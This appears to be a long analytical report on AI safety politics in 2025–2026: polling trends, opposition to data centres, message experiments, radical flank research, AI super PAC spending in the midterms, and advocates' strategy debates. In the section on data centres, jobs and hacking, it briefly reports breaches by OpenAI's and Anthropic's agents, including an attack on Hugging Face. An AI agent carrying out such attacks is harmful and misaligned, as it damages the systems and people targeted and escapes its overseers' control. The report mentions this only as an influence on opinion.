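Almost all the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the pause letter, the extinction statement and GPT-4 appeared. Concern then stayed level for three years, during which PauseAI held its protests, MIRI published a bestseller and more than 100,000 people signed the statement on superintelligence. The changes of a point or two since 2023 are within sampling error.

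Campaigning may have had an effect even if public opinion stayed flat, because something else may have offset it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and users tend to be more optimistic. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reported that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Growing use may therefore have reassured some people while warnings alarmed others, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it.

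Opinion on this question has also begun to polarise by party, which the overall figure hides. Concern fell ten points among Republicans after 2023 and rose ten among Democrats, with the largest changes among conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. Most of the Republican fall had happened by June 2025, when Trump was back in office and promoting AI. Party loyalty explains this better than campaigning does, since no safety group was trying to reassure conservatives. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's US branch told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that his movement had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

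A second series of surveys is harder to reconcile with steady persuasion by campaigners. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports three surveys that asked registered voters whether "artificial intelligence programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. In June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, 35% said good and 34% said bad. By July 2025 the figures were 48% and 28%, so chatbots had become more popular during two years of public warnings. In March 2026 voters were evenly split again, at 39% each. This decline in support came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

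In Ada Lovelace Institute surveys, the share of British people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in late 2022 to 72% in autumn 2024, Transformer reports. The institute surveyed about 4,000 people the first time and about 3,500 the second. The first survey came before either of the famous warnings, so most British people already wanted regulation when the campaigns began. With only two surveys, we can't tell when the increase happened.

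### High support and low priority

American support for regulation was also high early on. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a January 2024 poll in which 76% of voters preferred a local candidate who supported regulating AI because of its risks. In an April 2025 poll, 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a December 2025 poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in which 60% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said there should be more regulation to limit AI's harm to society.

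These three figures do not show a decline, because the questions differ. The first came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, and the question's wording gave respondents a reason to agree. The Annenberg centre asked the same question twice in 2026, and both times 68% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

Salience, how much an issue matters to voters compared with others, followed a different course. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the share of voters in Navigator's polls who said AI should be a priority for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026. Navigator normally interviews about 1,000 registered voters. With samples of that size, the sampling error on the change would be roughly three points either way, so the nine-point rise is probably real. But Navigator recruited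 its December sample from an opt-in online panel, whose members may differ from other voters in ways that this calculation ignores.

In September 2026, 60% of respondents named the cost of living as a priority, nearly four times as many as named AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, but that its importance had risen more over the past year than that of any other.

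Advocates often cite public support for a policy when they need evidence of salience, or how much the issue matters to voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered. The survey is decent evidence of which policy people prefer when asked, though it comes from a group with a stake in the answer. It provides little evidence of whether they would punish a politician who chose differently. Asking about urgency doesn't solve this problem. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in May 2026 said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but respondents can call every issue urgent.

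### The exit poll and its 56%

The figure that advocates quote most comes from an NBC News exit poll in November 2026. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Crowell & Moring cites this figure to support its claim that concerns about AI played a "seminal role" in the midterms.

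The question can't support that claim, because voters rated factors one at a time and did not have to choose between them. In the exit polling that the research company SSRS ran for a group of US media organisations, nearly nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). If the exact figure was 89%, then at least 45% of voters must have put both in the top two categories:

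89% + 56% − 100% = 45%

Their answers don't show which of the two mattered more to them. AI ranks much lower when questions limit the number of choices.

| Survey | What voters had to do | AI or data centres | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit polls, November 2026 | Rate each factor separately | 56% crucial or major | Nearly 90% crucial or major |
| Navigator, September 2026 | Name priorities for the president and Congress | 16% | 60% |
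| Navigator, after the midterms | Pick the five issues that most affected their vote | Not among the six that Navigator highlighted | 60% |

The last row comes from *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), which reports a survey of 3,000 midterm voters. Immigration had the lowest share of the six issues it highlighted, at 30%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in October. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that a Wisconsin poll found strong opposition to data centres, but that data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

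It is also unclear what the NBC question was about. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres, whereas The Free Press Journal and Crowell & Moring say it covered AI and data centres together. If it covered both, a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Other things presumably mattered more to them.

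### Data centres, jobs and hacking

Opposition to data centres grew faster in 2026 than any other attitude to AI in these surveys. Heatmap, an energy news and research company, found that the share of Americans strongly opposed to them rose from 24% in August 2025 to 37% in February 2026, 54% in May and 61% in August, according to *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026). Navigator found that opposition to a local data centre rose from 32% in December to 58% in September. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, cautions that many people remained unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them.

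The Annenberg surveys show that this anger depended little on views of AI itself. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in a February and March survey to 61% in a June and July survey of 1,320 adults. The share who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39%, and demand for regulation did not change. If a campaign had made people afraid of AI, those answers should have changed too.

The reasons people give for opposing data centres also mostly concern issues other than AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, describes an August poll of 1,000 adults. When asked to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Brookings' *Why data centers are a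 top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also links the issue to the cost of living and fears about jobs.

Fear for jobs has also grown. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The increase was largest among Democrats, from 58% to 75%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Safety groups talk about jobs less than unions do, and workers may also be reacting to what they see at work.

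NDTV Profit attributes the growth in concern during 2026 to both hacking and data centres. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents probably had some effect, but they can't have started the change. Blue Rose Research had already measured AI's rise in importance by January. In Heatmap's series, strong opposition to data centres grew by 37 points, 30 of which had come by May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible for the attack.

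The breaches could explain part of the later change. Navigator found that the share of voters who viewed AI favourably fell from 49% in December to 42% in September, while unfavourable views rose from 41% to 51%. Annenberg's stable results suggest that this shift came either before the spring or after mid-July, unless the two organisations' questions measure different things. The Napolitan results support the earlier period, although the timing of the breaches supports the later one. Two surveys nine months apart can't separate the effects of hacking, job fears, electricity prices and campaigning, all of which changed over that time.

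### Experiments with messages

Critics of the 2023 letters argued that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. This long-running dispute was well suited to a randomised experiment.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry in every group. With so many participants, a large distraction effect should have been visible.

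The result answers the objection for individual readers. It is weaker evidence on whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in a minister's diary or a parliamentary timetable, because people can worry about more subjects without needing more time to discuss them, but governments and parliaments have limited time. The participants also answered questions straight after seeing a few headlines, whereas a campaign has to reach people who are not being paid to read, and its effect has to last until they vote.

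Russell and colleagues report a message test that bears on how much campaigners should ask for. In December 2025, Navigator gave voters an argument for building more data centres, followed by one of two replies. The reply that accepted new data centres but demanded protection for consumers and the environment beat the argument by 44 points, while the reply that called for slowing or stopping construction beat it by only four. The second reply also attacked "tech billionaires", so the difference in demands may not explain the whole gap. The moderate reply's advantage may not have lasted either, since Boudreau found that by September most people wanted to slow or halt construction.

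### The radical flank effect

A movement's radical flank is the part that uses more confrontational tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. It may help the moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, told Transformer that both effects occur, and that violence is especially likely to harm moderates and radicals alike.

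Her example of the positive effect is Insulate Britain, whose members began blocking major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said that its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits the blockades with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. But gas prices were also surging that autumn, which gave households and politicians another reason to pay attention to insulation. Without a comparable case in which prices rose but nobody blocked roads, it is hard to estimate how much the protests contributed.

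Social Change Lab researchers measured opinion more directly for another climate group, Just Stop Oil. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 British people before and after a week of motorway disruption in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, a net gain of about 37 people in the sample. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group unexposed to the protests, and a UN climate summit held at the same time could have made people more aware of both organisations.

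Randomised experiments suggest that radical tactics can increase support for a movement's moderates. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had 2,772 people read about factions in the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate faction more when another faction in the same movement used radical tactics, although the description of the moderates did not change. Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect. However, in six earlier experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that more extreme protest actions reduced support for the movements that used them.

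These results may not fully apply to AI safety, because a contrast between moderates and radicals works only if people have heard of both. Friends of the Earth had been a household name in Britain for decades, but few voters could name an AI safety organisation of either kind. Protests by a couple of hundred people are also much easier to miss than a blocked motorway. A reader who learned about the movement from the attack on Sam Altman's home would have had no moderate group to compare with the attacker, and might have judged the whole movement by him. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy quoted by Transformer, has expressed a milder version of this worry, writing that a popular strategy links reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

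The experiments also suggest that demanding a permanent ban on superintelligence is not enough to make a request for safety audits look moderate. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics, rather than radical demands, made other groups look moderate by contrast. Most AI safety groups have done the opposite, combining very radical demands with legal and orderly protest.

### When politicians followed opinion

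Broad public support has not been enough to produce a federal law on frontier AI. That support existed by January 2024, but Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. The timing of the main state laws does not match how high a priority voters give AI either. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, when only 7% of voters called AI a priority. General approval of regulation may have made those laws safer to vote for, but it did not prevent the removal of SB 53's audit requirement.

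Politicians responded faster on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed his position. A politician's reversal months before an election, against the wishes of his own party's president, is good evidence that opinion moved policy. The US Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers, according to Crowell & Moring. Its sponsors had introduced it in September, so the midterms did not prompt the bill, though they may have helped it.

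Unlike with frontier AI, a voter can see where a data centre will go, estimate what it might do to her bills and name the official who can refuse it. No comparable official decides whether a company may train its next model. But even a visible concession can fall short in practice. After Abbott's announcement, Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits through an automatic system, which the state then shut down.

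## Campaign money and the 2026 US elections

Campaign money from AI companies, their executives and their investors was a new source of pressure on politicians in 2026, who had to weigh it against public opinion on AI. Two super PAC networks handled much of the money aimed at AI policy. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Public First started a few months later to oppose it.

Each network has one super PAC that backs Democrats, another that backs Republicans, and a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. The Leading the Future network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's page *Leading the Future*. The table draws on that page and Citation Needed's *Public First*, which both use federal filings, and on totals that NDTV Profit reported just after the election.

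| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million, to the nonprofit |
| Midterm spending, early November figures | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
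| Spending found in federal filings | $37.3 million on 50 races, by late November | $23.3 million on 14 races, by 22 October |
| Spent in support of Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Spent in support of Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Both networks claimed more money than their filings show. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the main committee's report to the Federal Election Commission (Leading the Future, 2026) shows that it received $25.2 million in the first quarter and had $51.1 million left at the end of it. By late November, the committee had reported receiving $75.1 million. The rest may have been pledges or gifts to the nonprofit.

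Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. That would leave about $40 million for elections, less than the $63 million Public First says it put into the midterms. The group may have raised more later, or its figure may include issue advertisements, which don't always count as election spending.

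Leading the Future's payments are also hard to trace. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations that listed mail centres as their addresses (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). By late October, more than $30 million had gone through such corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Voters could see which candidates the network was helping but not who made the advertisements.

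The two sides disagree less than their spending suggests. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children online, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. They mainly disagree over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

### Why the win rates can't be compared

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, or 89% excluding the two uncalled ones, and Public First's won 59%. These rates mostly reflect which races each network entered. A network that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its other races would still have an 83% win rate.

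Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also spent mostly in primaries, so their November totals include results from general elections in which they had spent little. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future could have spent more. According to Bot Mutiny, it had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash.

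Press reports identify five contested general elections in which at least one network had backed a candidate, sometimes only in the primary.

| Race | Leading the Future backed | Public First backed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | | Democrat |
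| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Scott Singer (R) | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | | Manny Rutinel (D) | Democrat |

On this list, Leading the Future won one race of four and Public First won one of two. The list is too short and too selective to show that Public First did better. Reporters were more likely to name Leading the Future's expensive failures than its narrow wins. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that several Republicans backed by Public First lost, but does not name them. If two more of them were in contested seats, Public First would also have won one race of four.

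Deciding which seats were contested is also harder once the results are known. Fox News described Flint's seat as reliably Republican before his primary, whereas Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* presents his defeat as one of Leading the Future's failed gambles. Without Flint, the network's record becomes one win in three races. The fair method is to set the categories before anyone votes, as Citation Needed's *Elections* does by using the Cook Political Report's late-October ratings.

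The Democrat won all five races, so party explains the results better than AI money does. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Groups unrelated to AI had much the same results. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, only 3% of the general-election money spent by SLF PAC, the main Republican group for Senate races, went to the winning side, compared with 100% for WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart.

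This national swing is also the best explanation for Graham's defeat, because Republicans were losing across the country, including ones with no help from AI donors. Leading the Future's network spent $5.2 million supporting her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, instead concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you".

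A national swing toward one party can't explain who wins a primary, since the candidates belong to the same party, but there are other confounders. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that Jessica Steinmann won a Republican primary in Texas after Leading the Future spent $500,000 on her, but Trump had also endorsed her.

### Bores, Wiener and Rutinel

Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, or 42% of their combined primary spending. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

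Bores's loss may have been a victory for industry money, but more AI money was spent for him than against him. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores had been nowhere near the front of a crowded field when Leading the Future first attacked him, and that the attack gave his campaign a boost. Lasher had once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the congressman whose retirement opened the seat, and could have won without any spending by AI groups.

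Two of Leading the Future's donors declined to give more after it won. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, three times what the network had spent against Bores, after heavy protest from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Fortune (2026) had already concluded in June that AI companies were getting very little for their spending across 35 elections.

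Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. UA.News reports that Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him. His rival, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his win. But he would have been a strong candidate without Public First or his AI bills, because he had represented the city in the state Senate for almost a decade and was well known for his work on housing.

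Rutinel made his work on Colorado's AI regulation central to his campaign, according to Miller and colleagues. A Republican had won the district by less than one percentage point in 2024, so even a small national swing would have been enough for a Democrat to win there. Rutinel's and Wiener's victories show that a record of regulating AI did not stop a candidate from winning, but not that it attracted votes.

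Jimmy Gomez's defeat is stronger evidence that pro-regulation money affected a result. Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a fellow Democrat. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that started in June to counter industry groups, spent over $1 million against him and $300,000 supporting her. Since both are Democrats, the national swing did not favour either of them. But Gomez had been vulnerable before, winning only about 51% of the vote in 2022.

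### Did the money silence candidates?

A super PAC can succeed without winning many races if other politicians decide that opposing it isn't worth the risk. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* argues that the crypto industry used money this way in 2024 to discipline lawmakers. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of technology companies, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety.

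If the campaign money was meant to deter candidates from supporting AI safety rules, many ignored the threat. After the June primaries, candidates who wanted such rules were "far from silenced", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). NDTV Profit counted dozens of Democrats who won in November on anti-tech platforms. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked technology executives for building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

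The industry's own network sometimes avoided the subject of AI. An early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised "American technology investment" but did not mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The network's money also did not always buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he ended up backing state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, called for federal safeguards.

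The spending may still have deterred legislators in ways that campaign speeches don't reveal. A legislator who drops a bill rarely explains why, and a candidate can attack data centres without promising to vote for audits of frontier models. Researchers could check whether lawmakers in the states and districts where Leading the Future spent money became less likely to sponsor AI bills than similar lawmakers elsewhere. Until someone does, it remains possible that a few bills were abandoned, although the evidence rules out a general silence about AI.

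### Whose interests Anthropic's money serves

Citation Needed notes the criticism that Anthropic funds safety politics because the resulting rules would help its business. Anthropic already has safety staff and published policies, so complying with new rules could cost it less than some competitors. Public First also supports export controls on advanced chips, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

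Public First's defenders can reply that such rules would also bind Anthropic, and that the company barred the use of its gifts in elections. Carson also said that employees of other AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, had donated. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* confirms this for the network's lead super PAC, but Anthropic employees, including Dario Amodei, gave about $3.15 million (64%) of the $4.91 million the PAC had raised by the end of September. The donors listed in the tracker include one OpenAI employee, who gave $5,000.

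The bar on election use also matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's staff and issue advertisements, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action gave $1 million to the lead super PAC, which was lawful and within Anthropic's terms as long as the money came from someone else.

A rule can benefit both the public and Anthropic, so the company's motive does not settle whether the rule is good. The more serious concern is that donors limit what the best-funded safety campaigners ask for. Despite shared donors, RAND backed licensing in 2023 when an Anthropic co-founder opposed it. Public First's main positions, on transparency, chip exports and state laws, don't put it in a comparable conflict with Anthropic. Its independence would be more convincing if it campaigned for something the company did not want.

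### Local votes and the new Congress

Forty-three cities voted to restrict data-centre development, according to NDTV Profit. These votes are better evidence of what people think about data centres than any congressional race, because voters decided on the issue directly, without having to choose a party. NDTV Profit does not say how many cities rejected similar measures, so the success rate is unknown. The restrictions apply only within each city and limit where companies build, not how they train or test AI models.

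In Washington, the Democrats' new majorities let them open investigations and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Passing laws is harder. Even if every Democrat votes together, ending a Senate filibuster takes four Republican votes, and overriding a veto takes 11 in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto favours lighter regulation, which his think tank, the libertarian Cato Institute, also prefers. Some Republicans are willing to work on AI safety. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen House members by December.

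Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That rule lets the network's allies in Congress block new duties on developers, but opponents can also use it to block the federal law the network wants, which would override state laws.

Deadlock in Congress would leave more decisions to the states, where Democrats also gained. Lau and colleagues report that the party now holds 30 governorships, has full control of six more state governments, and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

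## How advocates reassessed their strategies after 2024

About a week after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, AI safety advocates began publishing essays about what had gone wrong and what to try next. The writers knew about plans and conversations that left no public record, so their essays are informed testimony. But several were raising money for the kind of work they recommended, and most wrote before the breaches and elections of 2026.

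### Adapting to a Republican government

On 28 January 2025, Alex Lintz argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) that recent events had made many AI governance plans obsolete. He listed seven developments, one of which was Trump's presidency. He also thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks, might be less than five years away, that China was only three to 12 months behind the United States, and that companies would increasingly keep their best models for internal use. He thought plans that needed many years or a large American lead no longer made sense.

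He thought many advocates had assumed that another Democratic administration would follow Biden's. He advised them to redesign their proposals for Republicans, build contacts in the new administration and give Fox News the priority they had given the New York Times. He expected less from European regulation, from a national version of SB 1047 and, in the near term, from appeals to the American left. But he warned against alienating Democrats, who might soon regain power, and suggested that different groups could court different parties.

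Other advocates looked for measures that served a Republican government's existing aims. Tracking advanced chips, for example, could reduce smuggling to China and build the government's capacity to oversee AI. Whittlestone suggested AI-assisted vaccine research, which would appeal to ministers interested in innovation and might protect people against engineered diseases. She insisted that a policy must genuinely serve both aims, because advocates should not mislead governments into adopting safety measures.

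In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit of February 2025, Leicht doubted that relabelling the same demands as "AI security" would fool officials, who would recognise the experts making them. He argued that advocates would have to give up some demands to win Republican support, and he saw little discussion of which ones. One reader defended the security label, arguing that an AI system outside human control would itself threaten the state.

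Later events mostly support Leicht. The Trump administration kept the US testing institute, with "safety" dropped from its name, but Trump's June 2026 order covered only cyberattacks. Presenting AI as a security issue may have helped the institute survive, but it did not persuade the White House to test for everything advocates feared. Even this partial success is hard to credit to advocates' change of language, because Anthropic's Mythos model gave officials a separate reason to worry.

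### Leicht's warning about easy wins

Leicht also argued more broadly that the successes of 2023 had depended on conditions that no longer existed. Politicians had known little about AI and admitted it, so experts who could explain the technology could also recommend policies. His main example was Rishi Sunak. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and they could quickly find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. A reader compared this with the American debate over a nuclear test ban, in which equally qualified scientists contradicted one another and damaged their shared reputation for neutrality.

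Once politicians stop asking for lessons, advocates need some other way to influence them. Leicht considered three and thought AI safety lacked all of them:

- **Voters who care.** People told pollsters that they supported regulation, but they did not rank it among their priorities.
- **A party that adopts the cause.** AI safety was close enough to the Democrats to suffer when they lost, but not close enough for them to enact it when they won.
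- **Quiet agreement between the parties.** This works for cheap measures that few people notice, and many safety proposals were expensive or politically awkward.

He therefore told advocates to save their political capital and turn down "poisoned" wins, by which he meant state AI bills, another fight like the one over SB 1047 in California, and alliances with people opposing data centres or job losses. Each might give a group something to show its donors, but opponents could then blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause its allies had written.

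Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, replied that waiting would not avoid opposition, because companies notice a serious bill whenever it appears. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. He added that if advocates had warned of disaster for years without proposing a law, people would have doubted that they meant it.

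California's experience supports Green-Lowe. SB 53 became law later that year. Its safety rules can't have provoked Congress's first attempt to override state laws, because Republicans proposed the override in May 2025 and Scott Wiener didn't add the rules until July. State laws then gave Congress a model for federal rules. Leicht welcomed the Great American AI Act in *The Flood* (July 2026) because it offered a federal version of the most ambitious state laws in exchange for preemption. Companies would have had little reason to accept that exchange if states had passed nothing. If Californian advocates had taken Leicht's advice in 2025, the 2026 draft would probably have included less of what he welcomed.

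### Green-Lowe's case for paying advocates

The Center for AI Policy started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It told policymakers openly that its proposals were meant to prevent human extinction. Its model law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, would have created a federal oversight body and required independent checks on AI systems. Green-Lowe put the cost at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry.

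In spring 2025 Green-Lowe, the centre's executive director, announced that its traditional donors had declined to fund it further and that it would close within 30 days unless others stepped in. The appeal was the first of six planned posts making a broader case for advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. Companies gain most of the benefit from releasing a model early but bear only part of the risk. He argued that political work was needed to change this, because more research would only describe the problem better.

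To show how little regulation had to achieve to be worth its cost, he valued a life at $1 million and supposed a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

The result depends on the assumed 0.1%. It also concerns the value of having a law, whereas a funder needs to know how much a lobbyist improves the chance of getting one. Green-Lowe had weaker evidence on that question. He reasoned that experienced organisations would not keep paying for lobbying if it were useless, and that extra money must improve a campaign's chances. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richest groups were usually not the most likely to win. Green-Lowe also conceded that politics rarely produces measurable results on schedule.

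Another objection was that researchers and advocates have different skills, so moving money from research to advocacy would not create good lobbyists. Green-Lowe answered that groups could recruit and train lobbyists if funders committed for several years. His centre took all of 2024 to hire a team of ten, which he blamed on a small and uncertain budget.

He also wanted advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He argued that working through Biden's executive order had gained them a modest reporting rule and made Republicans suspicious of any measures that might have followed. A reader defended the order, arguing that a company that has to report bad test results has a reason to improve them.

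The centre's record shows that sponsors from both parties are not enough to pass a bill. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the newsletter that announced the centre's closure, Kraus listed eight bipartisan bills it had endorsed, on subjects from whistleblowers to synthetic DNA. Congress had passed none of them. Green-Lowe had better grounds for reporting that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for Trump's position. A year later, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to make testing mandatory.

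### Why the centre closed

Kraus said the centre closed after two years because it lacked funding. In a longer account, Tristan Williams also blamed hiring mistakes at the centre, and funders who preferred research and set too high a bar for advocacy. Some supporters suspected that large donors with ties to AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down.

Open Philanthropy's large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation complicate that suspicion. They funded both its charitable work and its lobbying arm, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. (A 501(c)(4) is a US non-profit that may lobby more freely than a charity.) Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in the field, was evidently willing to pay for lobbying. It may have disliked the Center for AI Policy's demands, management or results, but we can't tell which from its choice.

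Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in his conclusion, since he was arguing that funders undervalued groups like his while his own was running out of money. His three-to-one ratio deserves more attention than his account of the centre's usefulness, because someone else could repeat the count.

### Whether to talk about extinction

MIRI and ControlAI concluded that advocates had been too reluctant to say what they feared. ControlAI's leaders argue that politicians and ordinary people can follow the argument about superintelligence and do not want to die either, so explaining it frankly should work better than substituting a safer-sounding argument. Frankness also avoids the problem Leicht saw in relabelling, because nobody can expose a motive that advocates have already stated.

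The strongest objection is to what campaigners ask for. Charbel, the co-founder of CeSIA, thinks that groups demanding a moratorium sometimes neglect requests that could pass soon, such as mandatory incident reports. Officials may also stop listening to a group whose plan nobody in power supports. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI replies that when insiders count how often official documents repeat their wording, they are mostly counting ideas that officials already found acceptable, and that somebody has to make the other ideas acceptable.

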